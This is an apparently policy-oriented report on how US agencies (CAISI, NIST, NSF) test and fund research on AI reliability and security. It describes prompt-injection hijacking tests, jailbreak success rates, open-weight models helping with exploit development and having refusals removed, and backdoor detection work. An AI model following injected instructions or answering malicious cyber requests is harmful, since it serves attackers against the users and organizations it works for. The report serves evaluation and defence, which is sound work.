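CAISI reports capability and security separately; a more capable model is not necessarily more secure. Its first large comparison, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results.

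The differences in security were much larger. In tests of agent hijacking by prompt injection, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on American frontier models. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

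CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, though the underlying rates make the difference look less dramatic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

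By July 2026, CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. CAISI had changed its benchmarks since evaluating V4 Pro, dropping the abstract puzzles and adding ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. The results therefore do not show that China had caught up by two months since that evaluation.

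NIST describes agent hijacking as a key area of focus for the centre, and the GLM-5.2 tests show why the choice of attacks matters. CAISI put each model to work in a simulated office, then tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective ones against each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one attacker goal, with five runs per model.

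GLM-5.2's safeguards also depended on how a request was framed. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits but were less clearly malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology result doesn't show how dangerous the answers were.

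CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. It did not refuse to help with exploit development and offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps are harder, so the number of steps a model completes is not proportional to its capability.

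The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The American models are more capable, but their developers can monitor and block users. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, and those people can also remove its trained refusals.

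### Guidance for other testers

CAISI also advises others on how to test. In January 2026, it released draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), the main advice is to begin by writing down what the test should measure and how people will use the result. Automated benchmarks suit tasks with a clear structure, a checkable answer and little change over time. They work less well when quality is a matter of judgement, when conditions keep changing, or when a person works alongside the system.

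The hospital pharmacy from the first section could use a benchmark to check whether its ordering agent reads expiry dates correctly, but it would need a different kind of test to check whether pharmacists notice the agent's mistakes.

*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on uncertainty, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers the same 27 of 30 questions correctly every time. Its accuracy on those 30 questions is exactly 90%. But if the 30 are a random sample of possible questions, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, and the model's accuracy on the wider population could easily be 80% or 98%.

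CAISI recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between AI models. These statistical models can give more precise estimates than simple averages if the analyst specifies them correctly.

Uplift, the extra help that a person gets from an AI system, is also hard to measure with benchmarks. NIST is accepting comments on CAISI's November 2026 draft on the subject until 22 February 2027. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark developed with CAISI that consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered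 even when they had recognized that a question could have a harmful use. These scores measure whether models can and will answer such questions. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not.

Tests before release also cannot cover everything that happens afterwards. NIST AI 800-4 compiles findings from workshops and published research on how organizations monitor AI systems after deployment and what makes this difficult. At a separate NIST workshop in May 2026, participants warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorized actions by an agent, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An AI system may also behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure.

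The pharmacy would therefore need to record which version of the model placed each order and what information it used. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how its guidance on logs should change for this purpose.

### Federal purchasing and confidential tests

CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), announced in March 2026, is more relevant to the pharmacy's problem than its tests of Chinese models are. The agreement supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and compare AI tools. Smith (2026) reports in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that CAISI will provide ways to measure security, reliability and performance on an agency's own tasks. CAISI will also help write guidelines for tests before deployment and develop tools for measuring performance afterwards.

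The agreement also provides for hands-on testing in real federal workflows and for checklists that other agencies can adopt. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* notes that GSA was also drafting a contract clause that would let the government test AI systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". FedScoop asked GSA how it currently evaluates systems, what criteria it would use and whether it would publish the results, but GSA did not answer.

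Confidentiality is another obstacle to testing. Developers do not want to hand over their models, hospitals cannot hand over patient records, and leaked test questions may end up in the next model's training data. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work on this with OpenMined, whose PySyft software lets people analyze data that stays with its owner. Such a system might let the pharmacy test an agent on its real order history without giving the developer a copy. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, including on how to measure an AI system's effect on productivity.

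### How much the tests reveal about reliability

CAISI's published tests deliberately show much more about what models can do than about how consistently they do it. An attacker can try repeatedly and discard the failures, so anyone assessing whether a model could help an attacker should look at its best performance. CAISI therefore gives models ample time to reason and, in capability tests, switches off system-level safeguards. For PortBench, it reports the highest share of hidden checks that a model's program passed.

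The same success rate can be alarming in one setting and inadequate in another. In earlier tests, the two most capable public models completed the whole simulated network attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker whose model succeeds 60% of the time has about a 94% chance of at least one success in three tries. But a pharmacy would stop using an agent that got only 60% of orders right.

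The average scores in CAISI's published tables also don't show how consistent a model is. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark might always solve the same half of the tasks, or it might solve each task half of the time. In the first case, the pharmacy could learn which orders to give the agent, while in the second it would have to check every order.

Some of CAISI's results bear on reliability. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt from Z.ai that mainly told the model how to format its answer. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that models often make mistakes when someone rewords an instruction. The hijacking tests measure adversarial robustness directly, and they bear on reliability because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions is of little use for ordinary work.

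Sayash Kapoor, one of Rabanser's co-authors, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He said a tester who only checks whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way. CAISI is aware of such gaps. NIST's list of open research questions includes how to distinguish a system's best or worst performance from its "average-case reliability".

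CAISI could learn more about reliability from tests it already runs. It could repeat each task several times and publish how often the outcome changed, along with the results for reworded instructions. This would use more computing time but require no new authority or access to models.

### Comparison models, public benchmarks and unpublished results

CAISI's comparisons can favour American companies. For the GLM-5.2 report, it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them itself, without any screening that Z.ai or DeepSeek might add to their own online services. But it tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, including screening programs. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

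The comparison is still fair for an organization that wants to host a downloaded model, because the organization gets only the safeguards that come with the model. It is less fair as a judgment of Chinese developers. Separate results for American open-weight models would show how much of the gap comes from a model's origin and how much from its open weights. CAISI included one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation, but in its headline figures it compares DeepSeek with American frontier or reference models as a group.

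Commerce Secretary Lutnick added to the suspicion of bias when NIST released the 2025 evaluation, saying it showed that "American AI dominates". But the following year CAISI published two findings that an agency seeking only to flatter American companies would have had little reason to publish. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent on most of the benchmarks compared, and that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

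Relying on public benchmarks is a problem because a model may have seen the questions during training. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on CAISI's private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini fell by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%, while Opus 4.6 fell by 19 points and GPT-5.5 by only three. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini may both have benefited from seeing the public problems, or PortBench may simply be harder for models at their level.

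Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot check them for wrong answers or unfair tasks. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help. It could also give the private questions to a few independent reviewers who agree to keep them secret. Outside CAISI, NIST is also pursuing the use of unseen data through an evaluation platform (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

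The lack of published results is harder to defend. The public knows a good deal about how CAISI rates Chinese models but very little about what it found in American models before their release. The published tables include American models mostly for comparison with Chinese ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had also not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

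The GLM-5.2 report, which CAISI published despite the reported halt to publication, gives useful results on cyber and biological misuse without printing the dangerous questions or answers. CAISI could report on American models in the same form once they are on the market. If it published details of unreleased products, companies might share less with it.

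## What does the rest of NIST do on AI reliability?

Most of NIST's AI work happens outside CAISI, mainly in the Information Technology Laboratory, which has compared speech- and face-recognition systems for decades. The laboratory published NIST's main guidance on AI risk about nine months before the government announced the AI Safety Institute. It develops methods that any organization can use to check an AI system, and it runs tests that outsiders can join with their own models or data. Reliability is much more central to this work than to CAISI's, but the laboratory's newest programmes have tested only a few systems so far.

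### The AI Risk Management Framework

The laboratory released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. Organizations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI may adopt the framework voluntarily.

The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers an organization's policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" is describing the system, its setting and the people it could affect. "Measure" is testing the system and tracking the risks, and "manage" is deciding what to do about them. Governing continues throughout, while organizations apply the other three to each system and repeat them as it changes.

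The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the rest. A system is valid if evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a particular use, so an agent validated in small clinics may not be valid in a large hospital. The framework puts robustness to changing conditions under "valid and reliable" and resistance to attack mostly under "secure and resilient".

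The hospital from the first section could apply the framework to its ordering agent. Under "govern", it would name a pharmacist who can switch the agent off. Under "map", it would list what the agent may order, which shortages would endanger patients, and who might want to misuse the agent. Under "measure", it would run the agent on whole orders from its records, some of them reworded and some containing hidden instructions from a supplier. Under "manage", it might let the agent order bandages on its own but require a pharmacist to approve opioids.

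The hospital must choose its own pass mark, because the framework does not set one. To be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 5% of orders wrong, it would need 59 correct test orders in a row, since an agent with a 5% error rate would have about a 4.8% chance of producing them (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). For a limit of 1%, it would need 299. Both figures assume that the test orders are a random sample of the orders the agent will face and that errors are independent. Another hospital could follow the framework just as carefully but tolerate more errors, and so approve an agent that the first would reject.

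Companies like this flexibility. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They praised the framework for being voluntary and for providing a common language that works across jurisdictions. Their letter is good evidence that companies find the framework useful, but not that it makes their systems fail less often.

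The associations wrote because the department was preparing "targeted modifications". Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress, and no revised text appears to have come out by early December.

The revision may leave the material on reliability alone. A July 2024 companion document on generative AI proposes more than 200 actions for 12 kinds of risk, according to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024). Three of these risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) overlap with subjects that the Action Plan recommends removing from the main framework. The risk most closely related to reliability, a model's tendency to state falsehoods confidently, does not overlap with those subjects.

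NIST is also adding practical detail. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the main framework calls for without prescribing particular tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organizations using the draft follow four stages to build an evaluation around their own objectives. This would suit the pharmacy, which needs to test whole orders and would learn little from a general benchmark.

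### ARIA: testing applications with people

The laboratory's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which NIST announced in 2024, examines how an application behaves when people use it. NIST's earlier evaluations focused on accuracy, bias or individual technical capabilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and giving travel advice. NIST meant these harmless tasks to stand in for more serious ones. It told testers that plot spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information, and that invented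 travel facts represented any falsehood that a model states confidently (NIST, 2025). But a developer may protect dangerous information much more carefully than plot spoilers, so results for spoilers may not carry over to dangerous information.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent each application a fixed list of prompts, such as requests for the same Fourth of July barbecue for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it normally for as long as they liked, then rated its accuracy and said whether they would, for example, cook the meal. An application broke its rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it could not do well by refusing everything.

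Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues. NIST combined their judgments with the testers' questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. In NIST's three published examples, the red-teaming and field-testing scores are averages of the annotators' and testers' ratings, and the overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

| | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
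|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing columns because each covers a different application and task. But the differences within a column show why one kind of test may not be enough. Application B looked best on the fixed prompts and worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did the opposite.

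Ordinary users can also miss problems. In field testing, users gave the meal planner a score of 2.03, while annotators gave it 3.56, perhaps because users do not always notice an ingredient they had asked the application to avoid.

The index is still experimental. Basing the overall score on the worst level is cautious, but it hides improvements at the other levels. If the meal planner's field-testing risk fell to zero, for example, its overall score would remain 6.30. The annotators often struggled to apply the rules. In the larger of two sets of judgments on whether an application had broken the rules, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

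NIST plans to weight some indicators more than others and to report the uncertainty of the scores, which would help readers tell real differences from noise. NIST also lists a manual, dated September 2026, on planning ARIA-style evaluations.

### AITE: testing models on data they have not seen

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched on 27 July 2026, is meant to keep models from being tested on questions they saw during training. NIST (2026) invites data providers, such as a hospital with unpublished medical images, to contribute a dataset and a task, and model providers to contribute a model. NIST tests the model on the data in a closed environment, so the hospital gets results without publishing its images and the developer cannot train on them. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category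 for sensitive but not secret material.

NIST will publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty. This is a considerable advantage over CAISI's unpublished assessments, but developers choose whether to take part, so a company with a weak model can opt out.

The programme is still very small. It began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes all three tests as image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually but has set no dates, and progress will depend on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. It also warns that results on the current tasks may not carry over to others.

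Withholding test data also does not stop a developer from getting a high score by chance. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best score will be almost four points too high on average. NIST could reduce this error by limiting how often a developer may submit, or by retesting the best version on fresh data.

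### Dioptra and the taxonomy of attacks

In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free software that developers can use to test their own systems. Miller describes it as a platform for measuring how much particular attacks degrade a system's performance. A user chooses a model, a dataset and an attack, adds a defence if they wish, and compares the results.

Suppose the pharmacy uses a camera to read expiry dates. The model reads 97% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 60% of those that an attacker has subtly altered. The developer retrains it on altered photographs, which raises accuracy under attack to 88% but lowers ordinary accuracy to 94%. If all errors are equally harmful, retraining is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about one photograph in ten, because it loses 3 points on ordinary photographs and gains 28 on altered ones. Dioptra can measure all four accuracy figures,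 but the pharmacy has to estimate how common attacks are.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on models, gives testers a vocabulary for describing what attackers knew and could do. Without that information, a claim that a system withstands 90% of attacks means little. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin 2026), came out on 9 November 2026. Hamin wrote it with four co-authors, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

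If a supplier plants false information in data that will later train the pharmacy's agent, that is data poisoning, and the pharmacy's defence is to check the training data. Against prompt injection, the pharmacy should instead limit what the agent may do with text from strangers. The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. An attacker who has a copy of the model can often calculate which changes to an image will mislead it, while one without a copy may need many attempts.

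The new edition focuses on attacks on AI agents and adds a separate index for them (NIST, 2026). NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026. The laboratory has also helped test entries in TrojAI, IARPA's programme on detecting hidden backdoors in models.

### Standards for AI agents

In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative with the laboratory and NSF. According to Executive Gov, its priorities are to promote industry-led agent standards, support open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research agent security and identity. CAISI asked the public about threats, safeguards and ways of assessing agents, while the laboratory asked how organizations should identify agents and decide what those agents may do.

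The laboratory has since published ten design principles for AI agent identity and authorization, on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST drew on more than 600 responses to its original paper. The principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and limited, temporary and revocable access. They also call for organizations to keep the rules on what an agent may do separate from the agent's own decisions, and to record the agent's actions in a log it cannot alter.

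In the pharmacy, the agent would have its own account and could not use a pharmacist's password. An ordinary computer program would block any opioid order that a pharmacist had not approved, even if a hidden instruction had caused the agent to place it. These access rules complement CAISI's hijacking tests by limiting the damage when an attacker takes control of an agent.

Such rules do much less to prevent ordinary mistakes. If the agent is allowed to order bandages and orders the wrong size, it breaks no access rule. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had warned in November 2025 that capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks and that one error can set off others in an automated workflow. None of the initiative's three priorities directly addresses this problem, although standards for agents could eventually cover it.

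NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence plans to demonstrate the principles in business and consumer settings and then publish a practical guide.

### The centres run with MITRE

Since December 2025 NIST has also run two AI centres with MITRE, the non-profit that operates NIST's only FFRDC. One centre covers manufacturing and the other critical infrastructure. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would carry out two projects through these centres as part of the Genesis Mission, the DOE-led programme to speed up science with AI. NIST and DOE's Office of Science signed a memorandum of understanding on this work the same month, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

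The centres are mainly meant to put AI to use, unlike ARIA and AITE, which exist to measure it. But factories and power networks would be good places to study reliability, because a failure there can injure people or stop production. The centres could give NIST's other programmes data on real failures if the companies involved agreed to share it.

### Overlap with CAISI

Both parts of NIST write about how to test AI and how to resist attacks, and the boundary between their work is not always clear. CAISI's guidance on benchmarks covers some of the same topics as the laboratory's TEVV-Athlon draft. Smith describes CAISI's version as advice on automated tests of language models, whereas the laboratory's covers many kinds of AI systems. A hospital testing a language-model agent might need both. Some overlap is useful, since people who test models every day learn things that belong in general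 guidance, but NIST should make sure that the two documents use the same terms for the same things.

CAISI and ARIA also both study how people use AI, but they address different questions. CAISI's November draft deals with uplift, which matters greatly when a person wants to build a weapon. ARIA's field tests examine whether an ordinary user gets sound information and notices when it is wrong. Both need human participants, so they face similar problems in recruiting people, designing tasks and judging answers.

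CAISI and NIST's cybersecurity staff divide their work on incidents more clearly. CAISI's October practices are for companies that train or evaluate agents, while the cybersecurity staff are revising general guidance for organizations that respond to incidents. MeriTalk reports that the staff are considering splitting the guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, because a secure system can still cause harm by giving a wrong answer. The second part would be more useful to a pharmacy whose agent had ordered the wrong drug.

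CAISI generally concentrates on the most capable models and on threats to national security, and it often runs the tests itself. Its main audience is a small number of developers and government officials. The laboratory mostly provides methods, vocabulary and places to test for a much larger group of companies, hospitals, researchers and public agencies. Its work on the risk management framework also has a firmer legal basis than CAISI does, because the 2020 Act requires that work.

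NIST originally expected the laboratory and the AI Safety Institute to work together more closely on testing. Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems* reports that ARIA was expected to inform the institute's work, and that the institute's consortium might help produce similar evaluations on a large scale. CAISI's published reports on Chinese models use benchmarks, attacks and simulations, but no field tests. CAISI has access to the leading American models and the laboratory knows how to test an application with ordinary users, but NIST does not appear to have published an evaluation that uses both the access and the expertise.

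## What research on safe and robust AI does the National Science Foundation fund?

NSF pays university researchers to find out why AI systems fail, and how to show convincingly that a system will not fail in a particular way. Unlike CAISI, it does not test commercial models for the government. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on its main AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which has since closed to new applicants. It still funds related work through its AI research institutes and through grants on the theory and inner workings of language models. NSF also runs a shared computing service for AI researchers, which a House committee voted in June 2026 to make permanent.

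### How NSF chooses research

NSF usually starts with a solicitation, a public document that describes a subject, the money available and what applicants must propose. A program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, then reviews each proposal and usually consults three to ten outside experts. They judge whether the work would advance knowledge and whether it would benefit society. The program officer recommends an award or a rejection to a division director, and a separate office issues the grant. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. Researchers must report to NSF every year and, after the grant ends, write a short account of the outcome for the public.

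The hospital from the first section could not ask NSF to test its ordering agent, but a university could apply for a grant to study why such agents misread reworded requests. If the university published a remedy, any developer could use it.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF launched this programme in February 2023 with two private donors, the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The donors could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but NSF alone chose the winners, and the donors' employees could not take part in any proposal.

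NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* solicitation (2023) criticized the usual practice of testing a machine learning model on a fixed set of examples, because a good score gives limited assurance about conditions the examples do not cover. Checking every possible input may be impossible, so NSF suggested that researchers systematically generate test data from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. It also wanted better ways to monitor systems in use and to inspect their internal logic.

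Every proposal had to contain four sections, and NSF would return it without review if any were missing. The last column of the table shows how a team might have filled them in for the pharmacy agent.

| Section | What applicants had to explain | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Which parts of the system learn from data, and why they suit the task | A language model reads stock records and picks suppliers |
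| Rationale | What safety means for the whole system, precisely but in plain language, and why it matters | At most one order in 1,000 leaves a ward without an essential drug |
| Safety plan | The conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it is | Catalogues may change format, but stock records are correct |
| Validation | How the team would check that the technique works | Replay a year of orders in a simulation, then try the agent on one ward |

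These requirements are close to what Pan and colleagues ask of a valid reliability claim.

NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate at standard tasks. That was sensible, since Rabanser and colleagues later found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. For example, a team could study how the pharmacy agent handles renamed catalogue columns, but not how it handles instructions hidden by a supplier.

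Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on an actual system. Such experiments don't have to be expensive. One project under the partnership uses a set of small self-driving vehicles and a simulator, according to an abstract on GrantEngine, a website that lists federal grants.

NSF expected to make nine awards a year. In October 2023, it announced the first 11, worth $10.9 million in total, or about $1 million each. The second round began around autumn 2024. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists second-round work that runs until September 2027.

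### What the projects study

Most of the first 11 projects concern machines that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars, robots and power systems, or the learning methods that control them. Only two clearly deal with generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA with the University of Illinois.

The University of Virginia's CRASH project aims to find the rare situations in which self-driving software fails. If a fault shows up on one drive in 10,000, testers who choose drives at random would need about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Virginia team instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to produce rare but realistic scenarios that make the software fail. The team then improves the software to prevent the same failures from happening again. This search can find faults much faster than random driving,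 but it does not show how often they would occur on the road.

A second-round project at the University of Illinois is closer to the pharmacy's problem. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes the $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang to detect and reduce false, inconsistent and harmful answers from language models. Developers often rely on people to label bad answers, but this is slow, and people may disagree on the labels. Zhao and Zhang proposed measures that a computer can calculate from the model's output, using a branch of mathematics called optimal transport.

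Optimal transport finds the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a pharmacist asks the agent how many boxes of bandages to order. With one wording it answers 100, 110 or 120, each equally often, and with another it answers 105, 115 or 125. None of the answers match, but shifting each by only five boxes turns the first set into the second. If the second wording had produced 200, 210 or 220, the shift would be 100 boxes. Counting mismatched answers would treat the two cases as equally bad. The same idea works for text if researchers can measure well how far apart two answers are in meaning.

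An agent can be consistent and still give the same wrong answer every time, so Zhao and Zhang also planned to compare a model's answers with documents retrieved from the internet. This comparison helps only if the documents are correct.

It is too early to judge the programme by its results. Three-year projects from the first round would have ended around autumn 2026, and researchers then have 120 days to file their public reports. The larger projects may run until late 2027. NSF said it would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems are safe to use in unpredictable environments, and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Success by that measure depends on whether companies adopt the methods, which may take longer than the grants last.

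The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024. NSF now lists the programme as archived, and it appears to have no direct successor.

### Institutes, proofs and the inside of language models

NSF also funds a network of AI research institutes, which the 2020 Act provides for. Most are groups of universities that receive around $20 million over five years. NIST co-funds one, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), which the University of Maryland has led since 2023. TRAILS studies how people affected by an AI system can help design and govern it. In the hospital, for instance, pharmacists and patients might help decide which of the agent's mistakes matter most. An institute can keep computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists working together for years, which is difficult on a grant of $1 million.

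Other grants support theory that could eventually help with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame are working out how the elements of neural networks correspond to those of formal logic. They hope to obtain new guarantees for language models and new ways of explaining how they work, according to the award record in AI Analytics' *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models*. AI Analytics' *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI* describes a $600,000 project at the University of Washington that investigates why leading models do so well despite theoretical barriers.

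Proofs of this kind are a long way from covering everything a language model does, partly because nobody can write a full specification of a good answer. A narrow property, such as never ordering more than $5,000 of stock in a day, is easier to specify, but an ordinary program outside the model can enforce that limit without any proof about the model.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform on which American researchers can run large language models and see those computations. Many universities lack the hardware to run the largest models themselves. A researcher could use the platform to give a model the requests "reorder bandages" and "we're running low on bandages", and look for where it starts to process them differently.

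NSF also supports shared tools for testing. According to GrantEngine, one grant pays for a collection of data, language models, attacks, defences and evaluation software, and for a public challenge to find weaknesses in the collection. This work includes deliberate attacks, which the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program left out.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students access to computing that they could not otherwise afford. NSF has run it as a pilot since January 2024. It offers datasets, cloud computing, testbeds, software and teaching materials, according to *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, an article by MacKenzie for a group that supports the resource. Legis1 counts 13 federal agencies and 28 non-governmental partners in the pilot. DOE and the National Institutes of Health lead a secure part of the pilot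 for research that needs extra privacy or security protection. For example, a pharmacy's order history would need this protection because it might reveal patients' illnesses.

The pilot's early priorities included safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the use of AI in areas such as health care. Computer scientists who study why language models fail compete for the same machines as biologists who use AI to study proteins, and it is hard to tell how much of the computing has gone to safety research.

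On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would put NAIRR into law. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, fears that as models need more computing power, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The committee says it added a requirement that the resource's parts work with one another.

The committee worked from a text that Obernolte offered, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). It would let researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profits use NAIRR, along with federal agencies and FFRDCs whose staff show a need for it and small companies that have received federal funding. CAISI or a new research centre could therefore qualify. NSF could choose a non-governmental organization to run NAIRR, and could charge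 fees as long as some access remained free. NSF's AI institutes would have to share resources with NAIRR, and DOE and NIST would support it where practicable.

The text has some weaknesses for safety research. Its three stated purposes are to advance AI research and research that uses AI, to develop skills, and to expand research capacity. It mentions safety only in provisions on training users and reviewing the available resources, so it reserves no computing for safety research. It also authorizes no specific amount of funding. NSF's director does not have to set up the permanent resource until deciding that the pilot is successful, and the text gives no criteria for that decision.

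A bipartisan group of senators introduced their own version on 29 April 2026. It would direct NSF to establish the resource within a year of enactment, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026).

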